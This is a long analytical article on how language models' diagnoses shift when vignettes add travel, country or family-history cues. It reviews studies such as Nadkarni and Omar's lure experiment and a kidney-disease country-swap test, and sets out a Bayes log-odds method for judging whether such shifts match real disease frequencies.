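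The clinicians' average of 27.8% depends a good deal on who took part. The 12 family doctors, who see ordinary coughs and fevers every day, chose the lure in only 4.9% of cases with a cue. The rate was 13.2% among the 17 participants from Israel and 40.7% among the 26 from the United States. Nadkarni and Omar warn that these groups are small and that how they recruited participants may explain the differences. Still, the best models were much closer to the American participants than to the family doctors.

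### Whether a trip alone would do this

The study's main figures combine all kinds of cue, and the researchers give no separate result for travel. This matters because a trip can be much stronger evidence than a family history. Having a parent with a common disease might double or triple a patient's risk of it, while a trip to Nigeria changes malaria from almost impossible to a realistic explanation of a fever. Models might therefore choose the lure more often after a trip than after other cues, and more of the shift toward it would be justified.

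The totals put some limits on the effect of travel, depending on how many of the cues were trips. If seven of the 21 were, the models must have chosen the lure in at least 55% of their answers to the travel cases to reach 84.9% overall, even if they chose it every time in the other 14 families. The same calculation sets no minimum for the three frontier models, because their 59.4% could come entirely from jobs, exposures and family histories, although it would be surprising if they had ignored every trip.

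The researchers also didn't test a trip to somewhere with no relevant disease. Changing the man's trip to Norway would have shown whether models choose malaria more often after any travel or only after travel to Nigeria. An effect limited to Nigeria would mean they were using information about the place, perhaps giving it too much weight.

*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) included a control of this kind, though it tested cultural details rather than travel. The researchers took 150 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added details about the patient's cultural identity or background that should not have affected the answer. Accuracy fell by at most 3 to 7 percentage points. Neutral additions made little difference, so the extra length did not cause the drop. Naming the patient's identity usually reduced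 accuracy more than adding cultural context did.

That drop is far smaller than the one at Mount Sinai, probably because the added details had a different purpose. Nadkarni and Omar chose each cue to suggest a particular wrong answer and then offered that answer, whereas the cultural details were not paired with a wrong option. Exam questions also tend to include several findings that point to one diagnosis, which leaves less room for background details to change the answer. Together, the two experiments suggest that irrelevant details generally do modest damage, but that a detail does much more when it is strongly associated with a specific rival diagnosis and the symptoms are vague. An example is a recent trip to a malarial country in a patient with only a fever and aches.

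### Quick answers from a short list

Nadkarni and Omar turned off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Many of the 22 models had no separate reasoning mode, and this treated them all alike. The result therefore applies to immediate answers. The clinicians also answered quickly, taking a median of 7 seconds when they answered correctly without a cue and 12 seconds when they chose the lure after seeing a cue.

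Reasoning might reduce the effect. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* reports that asking models to reason explicitly made them less vulnerable when only one cultural cue had been added. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a comparison of 21 models on 29 vignettes, in which models designed for reasoning outperformed the others, but that comparison measured general diagnostic skill, with no misleading cues. Neither result shows how much of a 59% lure rate would remain if GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 could weigh the incubation period, the cough and the trip before choosing. Running the same cases again with reasoning switched on would answer this.

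The answer format also matters. As in TRINDs, a model could name only one disease, but here the lure was always one of the options. A model asked an open question might not have suggested some of the lures.

Forcing a single choice also hides how far a model's estimates moved. Because the researchers set the models to give their top answer with as little randomness as possible, a model that put malaria at 45% and a respiratory infection at 43% after reading about the trip would choose malaria every time. So would a model that put malaria at 95%, although only the second gives the cough almost no weight. A group of 47 clinicians would divide more evenly over a close case, because their estimates differ. The lure rates therefore show how often the cue changed the top answer, which is serious in itself, but not that models gave the cue three times as much weight as clinicians did.

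The cases also test for only one kind of mistake. The lure is wrong in all 100 families, so a program that deleted every trip, job and family history before answering would do very well. Researchers would need to mix these patients with ones like those in TRINDs, in realistic proportions, to find out whether a model uses place well.

### The other 79 families

The main result comes from 21 families, but the models answered all 100. Across all 100, the 20 models in the study's core panel chose the correct diagnosis 61.2% of the time without any cue, and the three frontier models did so 65.2% of the time. Both groups did far better on the 21 matched families, so they must have done much worse on the other 79, which the clinicians never saw. Subtracting the results for the 21 from the results for all 100 gives approximate results for those 79.

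| Models and cases | Chose the lure, no cue | Chose the lure, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core panel, 21 matched families | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
| Core panel, other 79 families | 29% | 50% | 54% | 43% |
| Frontier models, 21 matched families | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |
| Frontier models, other 79 families | 29% | 48% | 56% | 46% |

In the 21 matched families, the cue raised the lure rate by 87 percentage points for the core panel and 59 for the frontier models. In the other 79, it raised the rate by about 20 points in both groups, so the frontier models' advantage almost disappeared. The 21 families are clearly not typical of the whole set, and a difference this large is very unlikely to arise from random selection.

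Three of the strongest models available in June 2026 got only 56% of common outpatient cases right even without a misleading cue, which is strange. Perhaps many of the 79 descriptions fit more than one diagnosis, or the answer key is wrong for some of them. The models chose the lure in 29% of these cases without the cue, so the symptoms alone must often have suggested it. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely, even modest evidence should change which comes first, so some of the 20-point shift could be good reasoning.

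The clinicians could have helped to settle this, but they saw only the 21 families. Nadkarni and Omar cite the clinicians' 86.3% accuracy without the cue as independent support for the answer key. That accuracy supports the key for those 21 families, but the key for the other 79 rests on the judgement of the study's own physicians, who worked from guidelines and prevalence data. The 86.3% also doesn't show that the key is right when the cue is present. In that version, only 54.6% of the clinicians' answers matched it.

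The small number of matched families also makes the results less precise than the published margin of error suggests. For the frontier models' 59.4%, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way, based on 756 answers, but those answers come from three models that each saw the same 21 cases 12 times, three times in each of four orders. If each case either always misled the models or never did, the margin for a new set of similar cases would be about 21 points.

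Even so, the matched families are strong evidence that the effect exists. Nearly all the models gave the right answer, then most stopped giving it when one sentence was added. The figures for all 100 families are probably a better guide to the effect's usual size. Across them, the cue raised the lure rate by 35 points in the core panel and 28 points in the frontier models. The researchers also tried two other sets of instructions, which changed these rates considerably.

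### How exam questions could teach the shortcut

A language model learns from what people write, and people tend to mention a trip when it matters. In medical exam questions, a patient who has just returned from Nigeria often has malaria, because the question writer had a reason to include the trip. Many real patients with colds have also travelled recently, but someone writing a question about colds has no reason to mention it. A trip mentioned in the text a model learns from can therefore predict a tropical disease much better than a trip does in real patients.

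Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions about fever, and malaria is the answer to 100 of them. All 100 mention a trip to a malarial country, and so do 25 other questions that include the trip to mislead students. Malaria is therefore the answer to 80% of the 125 questions that mention such a trip. In the Belgian emergency department described earlier, 16% of the ill travellers from malarial countries had the disease. A model trained on this exam would learn the correct rate for exam questions, but it would overestimate the risk to those travellers fivefold.

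Guides for exam writers encourage this kind of selection. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) tells question writers at its medical school to include only the information needed to answer the question. The *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) from NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells question writers to leave out irrelevant details that might mislead.

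The National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-writes the US licensing exam, gives more detailed advice in its *Item-Writing Guide* (2021). In one sample vignette, a woman with breathlessness and a swollen calf returned from Europe the day before on a ten-hour flight. She has a blood clot, and the long flight is a clue. In another example, a young man from Greece has a form of anaemia. The guide warns that mentioning Greece would make the question too easy, because thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, is so strongly associated with the Mediterranean. But for a very rare inherited disease, it advises question writers to include the patient's ancestry, since students would otherwise have too few clues.

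The same guide also allows details that make a wrong answer more tempting. Its example is a 30-year-old farmer with wheezing and shortness of breath, whose most likely diagnosis is still asthma, not farmer's lung, a disease caused by mouldy hay. Nadkarni and Omar used the same kind of misleading detail. The guide describes such questions as suitable for more advanced candidates, while questions for beginners should have typical features. So a model trained on many exam questions would have been exposed to some misleading details, but probably fewer than helpful ones.

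### What question banks contain

Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime (2021) counted how often such details help in practice questions, although they looked at race and origin, not recent travel. In *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource*, they examined all 3,537 questions in a popular bank for the second stage of the US medical licensing exam. Only 123 (3.5%) mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or immigration in the question or in the explanation of the answer. The researchers judged that the detail was a clue to the correct answer in 55 questions, a distraction in 15 and simply descriptive in another 22.

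When the detail pointed to any diagnosis, it was the correct one almost four times out of five. For example, one patient had lived in Southeast Asia, which was a clue to a widespread form of tuberculosis. Immigration on its own may be less reliable. Cerdeña and colleagues say that references to it often suggested the wrong disease, but they don't give separate counts of how often it was a clue or a distraction. The coding also required judgement, and the two researchers who did it agreed only moderately on their first attempt.

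Other studies fit the same pattern. In *Race/Ethnicity in Medical Education*, Ripp and Braun analysed a question bank for the first stage of the exam and found that when a question mentioned a non-white group, that fact was central to the clinical decision. *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions* cites an audit of 3,566 questions from three medical schools in Australia and Europe. Of the questions about a patient, 89% gave the patient's age but only 7.2% gave their ethnicity. A detail that question writers usually omit can be a much stronger clue to the answer than one they almost always include.

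The computer scientist Abinitha Gourabathina says in MIT News' *LLMs factor unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, and that people then use the models for very different tasks. *MedFuzz* (2024) argues that the licensing exam's rules about patient characteristics carry over into MedQA, and warns that habits that work on exam questions could harm real patients.

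A model could also do well on these questions without learning to weigh evidence properly. *Counting Clues* (2025) shows that a simple probabilistic program can match a language model on multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA and Indian medical entrance exams. If adding up clues is enough for a good score, training on the questions does little to teach a model when a clue should count for less.

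A result from *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a benchmark of medical questions from across Africa, is consistent with this explanation. Models did better on questions that mentioned African places, such as one about a patient who had recently travelled to Uganda, than on questions that did not. The place may have given away the answer. But trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned places and may have made them easier, and *AfriMed-QA* calls the finding counter-intuitive.

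The exam explanation is still a hypothesis. None of these counts covers recent travel, and none of the studies traced a model's wrong diagnosis to exam questions in its training data. Exams are also a small part of that data. Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, and newspapers report on travellers who come home with Ebola, not colds. Models could have learned the same association from those texts. They might also have learned from ordinary conversation that people usually mention things for a reason, a sensible assumption that fails when a researcher adds a detail to mislead.

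The clinicians' results don't clearly support a link with exams either. Medical students, who are closest to their exams, chose the lure in 41.7% of the cases with a cue, compared with 15.7% for doctors in specialist training. But senior doctors, who took their exams longest ago, chose it in 29.2%. These differences may mean little, because there were only eight students and they were also less accurate without the cue.

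Changing how the vignette presents the trip, while keeping the facts the same, could test this explanation. For example, the vignette could include a clinic intake form that asks every patient about travel in the past month, with "Nigeria" as this patient's answer. The risk of malaria would be the same as when a sentence in the story mentions the trip, but nobody would have singled out the trip as important. If models have learned that a mention is itself a hint, they should choose malaria less often when the trip appears on the form. If they instead overestimate how many travellers from Nigeria have malaria, the form should make little difference.

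## Whether the shifts follow real disease frequencies

To judge whether a model gives too much weight to a trip to Nigeria, researchers need to know how much the trip should change the probability of a disease. If only the patient's location changes, they can calculate this with Bayes' rule and compare it with the model's shift.

### The size of a correct shift

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a disease by the likelihood ratio of the findings. Take the same patient, with the same findings, in places A and B. If the disease looks the same in both places, the likelihood ratio is the same too, so it disappears when we divide the odds for place A by the odds for place B:

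**posterior odds in A ÷ posterior odds in B = prior odds in A ÷ prior odds in B**

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the ratio on the left into a difference in log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds:

**change in log-odds = ln(prior odds in A ÷ prior odds in B)**

The right-hand side depends only on how common the disease is in each place, so a researcher can test a model without knowing how informative the symptoms are, which is often the hardest number to find.

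Suppose a disease causes 20% of fevers in place A and 2% in place B. The prior odds are 0.25 and about 0.0204, a ratio of 12.25, so the correct change in log-odds is 2.51. A model that gives the disease a 60% probability for a patient in place A should give it about 11% for the same patient in place B.

| Model's answer for place A | Model's answer for place B | Change in log-odds | Compared with the correct 2.51 |
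|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.41 | much too small |
| 60% | 10% | 2.60 | about right |
| 60% | 1% | 5.00 | twice too large |

Percentage points would be a poor measure of these shifts because, as in the earlier malaria table, the gap in points depends on the symptoms even though the odds ratio stays the same.

For an infection, the correct shift can be much larger. In the GeoSentinel records, malaria accounts for 69% of fevers in travellers returning from Western Africa and 2% in those returning from Southern Africa, which implies a change of 4.69 in log-odds. A model that gives malaria a 90% probability for a traveller back from Western Africa should therefore give it about 8% for an otherwise identical traveller back from Southern Africa. Nobody appears to have compared a model's answers with these figures.

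### What has to stay the same

The formula assumes that the competing diagnoses are comparable in the two places. If they differ, the likelihood ratio uses a different comparison group in each place.

For example, suppose malaria again causes 20% of fevers in place A and 2% in place B. Place A has no dengue, while in place B dengue causes 30% of fevers. Severe aches occur in 90% of malaria cases, 90% of dengue cases and 30% of other fevers. Aches then have a likelihood ratio for malaria of 3 in place A but only 1.9 in place B, where dengue also gives many patients without malaria severe aches. The correct shift for a patient with aches is now 2.98, so a model that shifted by that amount would seem to have shifted too far.

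Comparing two diseases at a time avoids this problem. The odds of malaria against influenza depend only on how common those two diseases are and how well each fits the symptoms, whatever other diseases are circulating. This method requires a probability for each disease on the model's list, but most of the studies described so far recorded only a single answer.

The same disease can also look different in residents and visitors. Adults who have had malaria many times develop partial immunity and often have milder symptoms than travellers, so the same symptoms may not be equally good evidence of malaria in both groups.

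The prior also has to account for everything else in the prompt. If diabetes is common in a country and causes much of its kidney disease, the country's name is evidence that a patient might have diabetes. Once the prompt states whether the patient has diabetes, the country's name adds nothing on that point, so the correct shift is smaller than one based on national figures alone.

Getting a probability from a model is also difficult. Researchers can ask the model for a number, ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, or read the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* cautions that a next-word probability is not a pretest probability. Counting answers is imprecise. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a diagnosis with a probability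 of 1% may never appear.

### Changing the country in kidney records

The most direct published test concerns chronic kidney disease, which is lasting kidney damage or loss of kidney function. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, used the records of 284 adults from a community survey in Mirzapur, Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early kidney disease. Each prompt listed a few facts about the person, such as whether they were over 60, had diabetes or high blood pressure, or had red blood cells in their urine. The model had to answer 1 for kidney disease or 0 for none.

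Munira and Kabir tested two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. When the prompt gave the true country, Bangladesh, both models correctly identified whether 156 people had kidney disease, 65 with it and 91 without. For these people only, the researchers replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries and asked again.

| Country in the prompt | Kidney disease cases that Qwen detected, out of 65 |
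|---|---|
| Bangladesh (true), Canada, China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Spain, United States | 65 |
| Australia, Fiji, Finland, France, Italy, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 57–59 |
| Bhutan, Maldives, Mauritius, New Zealand, Tonga, United Arab Emirates | 53–55 |
| Afghanistan | 51 |
| Iceland, Norway | 50 |

Mistral detected all 65 cases of kidney disease for every stated country except Iceland, where it missed two. It also correctly cleared all 91 people without the disease, except when the prompt said they lived in the United Arab Emirates, in which case it wrongly diagnosed 20 of them.

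Munira and Kabir found no consistent match between these changes and how common kidney disease is in each country. They judged this by inspection and did not calculate a correlation, but the countries they mention support their conclusion. Kidney disease is relatively common in Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, for which Qwen detected 53 to 55 cases. It is much less common in Finland, Italy, France, Norway and Iceland, for which Qwen detected about 55 on average. Qwen detected more cases for Finland than for Tonga, and almost the same number for Afghanistan as for Norway and Iceland, so the results for Norway and Iceland are not good evidence that Qwen lowered its estimates for low-risk countries.

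The results for the United Arab Emirates are even harder to explain by prevalence. When the prompt named that country, Qwen found kidney disease in at least ten fewer people, while Mistral found it in 20 more. The country's actual rate of kidney disease can't justify both changes.

### How far to trust the kidney result

The study kept only people whom both models had classified correctly, so any later change in an answer had to be a mistake. This may make the effect look more harmful than it is. If altering any word in the prompt changed 10% of Qwen's answers at random, Qwen would detect about 58 or 59 of the 65 cases, roughly the result for Finland. Among all 112 people with kidney disease, the same random changes would also correct some cases that Qwen had missed, but the study excluded those people.

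The selection also undermines the significance tests. Munira and Kabir used McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. For the 65 people with kidney disease, changes in one direction were impossible. With the exact form of the test, any six changed answers, the number Finland had, would then be statistically significant even if the changes were random.

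The researchers did not test an irrelevant change, such as a different patient name or an invented country, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from Qwen's associations with Norway and how much comes from a small model's sensitivity to any change in wording. Still, the choice of country affected Qwen's answers, since naming China changed none of the 65 and naming Norway changed 15. The changes mostly affected the same few borderline patients.

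The models answered only 0 or 1, so the results can't show how far their estimates moved. The forced choices in Nadkarni and Omar's study have the same limitation. Next-word probabilities are available for both models, so someone could repeat the experiment with all 284 people and measure the change in log-odds for each country, although those probabilities are hard to interpret.

Kidney disease is also a demanding test, because the correct shift is small. If the disease affected 15% of adults in one country and 7.5% in another, the log-odds should change by only 0.78, and by less once the prompt mentions diabetes, blood pressure and age. A model could miss differences of that size and still reflect the fact that malaria is common in Ghana and absent from Iceland. The study is therefore good evidence that a country's name can change a small model's answer for reasons unrelated to prevalence,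 but weak evidence about how larger models handle infections.

### Shifts in other experiments

No published study of an infectious disease appears to use this design. The closest is the TRINDs experiment that changed patients' stated location to San Francisco, but it measured only whether the model still named the original disease. Experiments on related questions have found some shifts that were too small and others where there should have been none.

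*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' predictions of people's life satisfaction with survey answers. After accounting for income, health, education and employment, the surveys still showed large differences between countries, from 2.1 points below the reference level to 1.0 above it. All four models substantially understated these differences, although the prompts named each person's country. The test is fair because the adjustment removes the part of a country's effect that the other details explain. The result may not hold for diseases, though, because models may have learned far more about where malaria occurs than about how satisfied people are in Peru.

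Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, changed the starting risk directly for intensive-care patients. They kept a patient's current evidence the same but told the model that the previous assessment had put the risk at either 10% or 90%. The models' estimates differed by 26.2 percentage points on average. If the earlier assessment were a true prior, independent of the current evidence, the log-odds should have changed by 4.39. A 26-point rise changes the log-odds by only about 2.2 if it goes from 5% to 31%, and by about 1.1 if it goes from 37% to 63%, so the models probably moved too little by that standard.

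But the earlier assessment was of the same patient, and newer evidence might make much of it obsolete. Zeng and Zhang treat its influence as a failure, so they would consider a smaller shift better. Judging whether a shift is too large or too small requires deciding how much weight the starting information should get. For a patient's location, disease statistics can determine that weight.

Sometimes a patient's location should not change how likely one diagnosis is relative to another. If a patient has not travelled, malaria is less likely and every other diagnosis becomes slightly more likely in proportion, so asthma should not become more likely relative to bronchitis. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined changes of this kind in five small models. They hid and revealed parts of each case and measured how strongly the model preferred one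 diagnosis to its closest alternative.

Five medical reviewers then judged 130 of the largest effects. They accepted 111, questioned 8 and rejected 11. The rejected effects included cases in which "no recent travel" increased a model's support for asthma, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves. When Liao and colleagues removed or rewrote the travel statement, the model's preferences changed strongly in 11.6% of the cases where they had expected a large effect, compared with 5.6% of control cases. They consider this difference modest, but it suggests that small models sometimes treat a travel history as a clue about diseases unrelated to travel.

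### Whether models know the frequencies

A model can't reliably make the right shift unless it knows how common the disease is in each place. For *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 21 questions about disease frequency, each on two different dates in late 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of official or published figures. ChatGPT-4 was right 76.2% of the time, Google's Bard 50.0% and ChatGPT-3.5 45.2%. Even ChatGPT-4 gave consistent answers on the two dates for only 71.4% of the questions.

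These chatbots are long out of date, and the questions covered only the United States and four noninfectious conditions: high blood pressure, diabetes, laryngeal cancer and the nerve disease ALS. A model that can state a statistic correctly also may not use it when diagnosing a case.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) addresses diagnosis more directly. It compared a language model's estimates of the probability of disease before any test with those of 553 clinicians. For a patient with possible pneumonia, the reference range was 25% to 42%, but the model's median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. For breast cancer, the reference range was 0.2% to 0.3%, but the model's estimate was 1% and the clinicians' was 5%. The model overestimated the probability of disease in both cases, though by less than the clinicians did.

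An error like this does not necessarily distort the effect of location. If a model overestimates the odds of malaria fivefold in both Ghana and Norway, the two errors cancel, and the change in log-odds between the countries is correct. Its diagnoses could still be wrong in both countries, so researchers need to test the starting probabilities and the shifts separately.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison with measured data. It uses ten large US datasets on health, work, education and other subjects, including a national telephone survey that provided the rates of diabetes, asthma and other conditions in each state. Models scored 0 if they did no better than a crude guess and 100 if their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the survey data.

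On questions that gave one characteristic, such as a person's state or age, the best downloadable models scored 41 on average when they had to choose a probability from a list. When the researchers posed the survey question and read the model's probability for each possible answer, the best score was 22. With two to five characteristics, the scores were 33 with the list and 17 with the survey question. The way a researcher asks can therefore affect the result as much as what the model has learned, which complicates any measurement of log-odds.

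OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini outscored the downloadable models on a subset of the harder questions. But a program that ignored every personal characteristic and always gave the correct national average would have scored 46 on that subset. Plečko and colleagues say that all the models would score close to zero if measured from this baseline.

That program makes no shift at all, but it was given the true average, which the models had to estimate. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the models' shifts were worthless. A model could estimate the differences between groups perfectly and still lose many points because its overall level was wrong, and the published scores don't separate these two kinds of error. The questions about states were also difficult in the same way as the kidney test, since diabetes and asthma rates vary much less between states than malaria rates do between countries.

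### The patients that models invent

Asking a model to invent patients is another way to find out what it has learned about disease frequencies. If it writes 100 cases of tuberculosis, the backgrounds of those patients show whom it associates with the disease. Zack and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and compared the patients' race and sex with US disease statistics. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often words for 18 diseases appeared near words for racial groups in 1.2 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of the kind of web text that companies use to train models. It then compared these counts with Zack and colleagues' results.

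GPT-4 exaggerated some real differences. Asian Americans are more likely than other Americans to have hepatitis B, and the web text mentioned them with the disease slightly more often than the statistics would justify. GPT-4 made far too many of its hepatitis B patients Asian and too many of its HIV patients Black. A base-rate shortcut would similarly exaggerate differences between places by shifting diagnoses too far.

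The counts did not always predict what GPT-4 wrote. It overrepresented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although the web text underrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or connect a group with a disease through something else, such as poverty. The program in *Counting Clues*, which ranks diagnoses by how often they appear in training text alongside the findings in a case, would follow the counts much more closely than GPT-4 seems to have done. Given a patient's location, it would favour diseases that people often write about together with that place, regardless of how many patients there have them.

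*Cross-Care*, a 2024 benchmark, also found gaps between models' estimates and real disease rates across US demographic groups. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on three Chinese models and analysed 8,289 invented cases. The results for ethnic minorities show why these studies are hard to interpret.

| Source of the cases | Minority share, hepatitis B | Minority share, high blood pressure | Minority share, diabetes |
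|---|---|---|---|
| National data for China | 11.6% | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen | 27.0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Ernie | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Baichuan | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen wrote too many minority patients for every disease, so the high share of minority patients in its hepatitis B cases doesn't by itself show that it exaggerates the link between the two. Comparing hepatitis B with another disease corrects for this. In the national data, the odds that a patient belongs to a minority are 1.6 times as high for hepatitis B as for diabetes, and in Qwen's cases they are 1.5 times as high. Qwen matches the national data less well when hepatitis B is compared with high blood pressure, where the odds are 1.1 times as high in the national data and 1.5 times as high in Qwen's cases.

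Someone asked to write one typical Chinese patient will probably choose a member of the Han majority, and would make the same choice if asked a hundred times. Invented cases therefore tend to exaggerate whatever is most common, so the zeros for Baichuan don't prove that it had learned that minorities never get these diseases. Averages across models can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues combined the three models, they found no significant ethnic bias for hepatitis B, because Qwen's excess offset the shortage in the other two.

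None of this evidence directly measures the effect of location, and inventing a patient is a different task from diagnosing one. For infectious disease, researchers could run a better test by setting the same vignette in 20 countries, asking a model for the probability of malaria, dengue and influenza in each, and comparing the changes with current surveillance figures.

### Outdated disease geography

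Even a model that had learned disease frequencies perfectly would be using past frequencies. Chagas disease, one of the two infections in the Brazilian study, is endemic in Latin America. da Silva and colleagues note that doctors in countries where it is not endemic now diagnose it more often because of migration. A model that had learned only to associate Chagas disease with Latin America might not suggest it for someone with heart failure who grew up in Bolivia but lives in Madrid.

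The log-odds formula gives the size of the error that such a delay causes. Suppose the share of a European city's heart-failure patients who have Chagas disease rises from 0.1% to 1%. The correct change in log-odds is 2.31, almost as large as the change between places A and B in the first example. A model that still used the old figure would be wrong by that amount for a patient whose address was the only clue to exposure.

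Training a model on newer text may correct only part of the error, because the older text remains in the training data. If nine-tenths of that data reflected an old frequency of 0.1% and one-tenth a new frequency of 1%, a model that simply averaged them would estimate 0.19%, and its log-odds would still be 1.67 too low. Real models don't average this simply, and they may give more weight to recent sources or to text that includes a date.

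*Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* collected diagnoses from many models for a few invented patients and found a hint of this problem. The models mentioned HIV or AIDS 24 times across several cases, although only one patient had relevant risk factors. They never mentioned COVID-19, even though their training data extended beyond 2020. The demonstration was small, and COVID-19 may not have been a good explanation for any of the patients. Models from European developers mentioned Mediterranean fever 2.0 times per model, compared with 5.6 for American models, so a model's country of origin seems to be a poor guide to which regional diseases it recognises.

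Most comparisons with disease statistics would not detect outdated knowledge in the models. Zhu and colleagues asked only about periods before 2021, because ChatGPT's training data ended in September of that year. When they gave ChatGPT-4 the reference documents, its accuracy rose to 89.5%, but those documents covered the same earlier years.

The statistics that researchers use to judge a model can be outdated too. If malaria's share of travellers' fevers has changed since the GeoSentinel records ended, a model that had learned the newer pattern would appear to be wrong.

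## Which answer is right for a traveller with a fever

Disease statistics can also help check whether an answer key is right. The 22-year-old man in the Mount Sinai study has had a fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and came back from Nigeria about a week ago. Nadkarni and Omar marked an upper respiratory infection as correct and called malaria "far less probable". A specialist in tropical medicine might object that malaria is the most common cause of fever in patients who return from West Africa. Both could be right, because they may be thinking of different groups of patients. A doctor might need to test for malaria either way.

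Nadkarni and Omar chose each correct answer by how common the possible diagnoses are in patients with those symptoms. Their references include a review of the most common conditions in primary care, which is a sensible starting point for a man who has stayed at home. Once the doctor knows that a patient has visited Nigeria, the relevant group is people with a fever after such a trip, and malaria is much more common among them.

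The researchers point out that their comparison of the two versions of a case doesn't depend on how common a disease is in a given setting. That is true of the size of the shift towards malaria, but whether the shift is a mistake depends on how common malaria is.

### Which travellers the figures describe

The GeoSentinel records seem to support malaria as the answer, but they come from a network of specialist clinics, which few people with a cold visit. Among people in these records who fell ill after visiting Western Africa, Mendelson and colleagues counted 1,809 cases of malaria, 396 of an unspecified viral illness without a rash, and 124 upper respiratory infections.

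Malaria's 69% share of fevers from Western Africa is also a share of systemic illnesses only, meaning ones that affect the whole body, so it probably leaves out many patients with a cough like this man's. *Fever in returned travelers* (Wilson, Weld and colleagues, 2007) sorted 6,957 feverish GeoSentinel patients by type of illness. About 35% had a systemic illness, 15% had a fever with diarrhoea and 14% had a fever with a respiratory illness. Malaria was the diagnosis in 21% of all the patients, but it made up about 60% of the systemic group if nearly all the malaria cases were in that group.

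Two other sources give lower figures. *Etiology and outcome of fever after a stay in the tropics* covers 1,842 episodes of fever, and malaria caused 35% of those that followed a stay in Africa. *High rate of undiagnosed cases of fever among returning travelers* (Caronni, Pieruzzi and colleagues, 2026) covers 778 adults who came to a Milan hospital centre between 2018 and 2024, had developed a fever within 30 days of returning, and had a malaria test. Of the 399 who had been to Africa, 69 (17%) had malaria.

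| Patients | Share with malaria, by place visited |
|---|---|
| Systemic feverish illness at specialist clinics, 1997–2011 (Mendelson and colleagues) | Western Africa 69%, Central Africa 67%, Eastern Africa 35%, Northern Africa 17%, Southern Africa 2% |
| Any fever after a stay in the tropics (*Etiology and outcome of fever after a stay in the tropics*) | Africa 35%, Asia 9%, Latin America 4% |
| Fever and a malaria test at a Milan hospital centre, 2018–2024 (Caronni and colleagues) | Africa 17%, elsewhere about 1% |

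The reason for the trip also matters. In Milan, 38 of the 96 people (40%) who had been visiting friends and relatives had malaria, compared with about 2% of the tourists. The share of feverish travellers with malaria fell from 12.4% in 2018 to 3.9% in 2024. Caronni and colleagues could not attribute the fall to fewer trips to Africa or better use of preventive tablets.

None of these groups matches the patients at an ordinary walk-in clinic, where Nadkarni and Omar set their cases. People with mild symptoms are less likely to go to a hospital or a tropical medicine specialist, so malaria probably makes up a smaller share of cases at a walk-in clinic than in any comparable row of the table.

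Hospital records also undercount ordinary infections, because doctors test for them less often. Everyone in the Milan study had a malaria test, but only 44 of the 778 had an influenza test, and ten of those were positive. Doctors presumably tested the patients they suspected of having influenza, so the same rate wouldn't apply to everyone, but they must have missed some cases. Of all the travellers, 57% left without a diagnosis. A table of confirmed diagnoses therefore makes malaria look more common, relative to colds and influenza, than it is.

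### An estimate for the man from Nigeria

The Milan figures give a rough estimate of this man's risk. A 17% chance of malaria after a trip to Africa corresponds to odds of about 0.21. In the Belgian emergency department described earlier, respiratory symptoms had a likelihood ratio of 0.34 for malaria. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.07, or a probability of about 7%.

Malaria is a greater risk in Nigeria than in the average African destination. In the GeoSentinel records, the odds that a systemic fever was malaria were 2.2 times as high after travel to Western Africa as after travel to Africa as a whole. Applying that factor raises the estimate to about 14%. Both numbers are rough, since they combine patients from different hospitals and years, and a walk-in clinic would probably see a lower rate.

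The timing fits either diagnosis. His fever began about two days after he came home. Influenza usually takes one to three days to develop, and Huits and colleagues note that travellers can catch it in transit, so he may have caught it on the flight. *Plasmodium falciparum* malaria usually takes at least six days, so a mosquito would have had to infect him at least four days before he left Nigeria.

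The published summary of the case doesn't say how long he stayed. *Fever in the Returning Traveler* (Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues, 2026), an overview for emergency doctors, gives the example of a person who spends one night in a malarial region and has a fever the next day. Malaria from that trip is biologically implausible, however common the disease is there. A two-week stay would leave plenty of time for malaria to develop. Whether he took preventive tablets would matter too.

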